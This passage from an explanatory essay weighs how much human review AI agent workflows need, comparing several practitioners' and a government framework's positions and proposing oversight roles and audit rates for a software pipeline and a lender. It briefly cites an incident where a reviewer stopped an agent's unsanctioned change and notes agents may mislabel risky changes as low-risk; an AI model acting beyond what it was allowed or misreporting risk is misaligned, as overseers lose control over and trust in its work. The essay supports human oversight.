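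The contact for affected people needs the file, the time to listen, and the power to correct a decision or reach someone who can. A long run of complaints without a reversal suggests she lacks that power. If no one complains, applicants may be satisfied or may not know she exists. AI can handle disputes about facts, but objections to the rule itself have to reach the people who set it. The contact should also pass complaints to the standards writer and the auditor, who may have no other way to learn that an applicant's file lists someone else's debts.

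### Should anyone read the output?

Almost everyone who writes about these workflows gives people some role. They disagree mostly about whether a person should examine the output before it takes effect.

Osmani argues that human judgement moves to other points in the process. People decide what to build, shape the design, set the quality bar and judge whether the evidence is good enough. They read code where the automated checks are weak or a mistake would be serious. In an earlier essay, he gives an example of how this saves effort: a person reads a 200-line plan instead of searching 2,000 lines of finished code for the decision behind it. His position assumes that stakes vary, that most mistakes outside the risky areas can be reversed, and that someone can tell beforehand which areas are risky. The last assumption is the weakest, because if an agent wrongly labels a change to payment records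 as low-risk, no person will read it. The auditor should therefore sample changes labelled low-risk too.

Grazier wants a person to make the final decision on every change. He treats his reviewing agents' verdicts as advice, because an agent can find a problem but can't decide that it is acceptable. He also forbids agents to suggest reviewing only a sample of changes or shipping some kinds of work on tests alone. An open-source maintainer makes a similar case in *Adventures in Nodeland*, arguing that his name is on the code and he can't outsource his judgement. This position assumes that the stakes are high, mistakes are hard to reverse, and checks miss too much. Those assumptions are reasonable for Grazier's product because it holds private data, and nobody can take back a leaked message.

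It also assumes that the person reads carefully and that the volume stays low enough for that. Grazier accepts that he is the bottleneck and thinks the right limit is what he can read carefully in a day. At 600 changes a day, the software company would have to give up most of its output or let him become another clerk who clicks "approve". Human refusals do sometimes matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a reviewer who stopped an agent's unsanctioned change.

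StrongDM holds that no person should review the code. Zero Shot Press's *The Software Factory* traces this position to the founding principles of the team, which began work in July 2025. The position assumes that hidden tests catch nearly everything that matters, and that whatever they miss will become visible early enough to undo without unacceptable harm. Those assumptions are plausible for the export button but harder to accept for software that controls who can open which files, because a wrongly opened file may cause harm before anyone notices. StrongDM's people still had to decide what the tests should check, so they had moved their judgement from the code to the tests, as Osmani recommends, and had also stopped reading code altogether.

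These positions suit different kinds of work more than they contradict each other. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude classified only 0.8 percent of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. The classification may be imperfect, and half the actions came from software engineering, but the result suggests a company could save its most careful review for a small share of actions. Cate's team gives database changes more human review than other work. Same-day emergency releases fell from about ten in August to one in September, though about half of August's came in the week of the product's launch.

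Singapore's government takes a similar middle course. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says humans must remain accountable, but that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. The framework suggests human approval at significant checkpoints and audits of whether those approvals work, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

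### Roles for the pipeline and for the lender

Most of the pipeline's changes are easy to undo, so the company can ship them without human review and have people carefully review only the six database changes. The lender's refusals are harder to undo, and its checks can't detect some of the errors, so it needs more people who talk to applicants. It doesn't need anyone to confirm every refusal.

| Role | Overnight pipeline | Lender |
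|---|---|---|
| Sets the aim | Product manager | Credit committee, after hearing from borrowers |
| Writes the standards and checks | Senior engineer, using reports from customer support | Specialists in credit risk and fair lending |
| Decides escalated cases | Engineer on duty, who also reviews database changes | Loan officer who can approve a loan |
| Audits finished work | Engineer from another team | Reviewer outside the lending department |
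| Stops the workflow and leads the repair | On-call engineer | Operations manager who can hold back refusals and reopen files |
| Owns the workflow | Head of engineering | Named director |
| Deals with affected people | Support manager who can arrange a refund | Appeals officer who can reverse a refusal |

For the pipeline, the auditor could examine 60 changes a day for the first week and after every change of model. At other times, auditing 12 changes a day would take two hours and reach 300 in 25 days. With another hour for the database changes, people would spend three hours a day reading changes instead of 100. If the audits find too many faults, the company can pay for better checks or review more kinds of change.

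The lender can also make its refusals easier to reverse. If it sends each applicant the facts behind a proposed refusal and waits a few days before making it final, some people will correct the record while the loan is still available. The delay also gives the operations manager time to hold back a bad batch. Waiting hurts applicants who need a quick answer, so the lender could let them choose an immediate decision and appeal afterwards. The lender still has to meet its legal duties, which may require trained overseers and human intervention on request.

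Neither company needs seven new employees. The product manager can write some of the standards, and the engineer on duty can also be on call. The auditor should stay separate from the owner and the standards writer, because she may have to report that one of them has failed. A company with two engineers can't do that with its own staff, but it could pay an outsider for a week of auditing or exchange auditors with another small firm.
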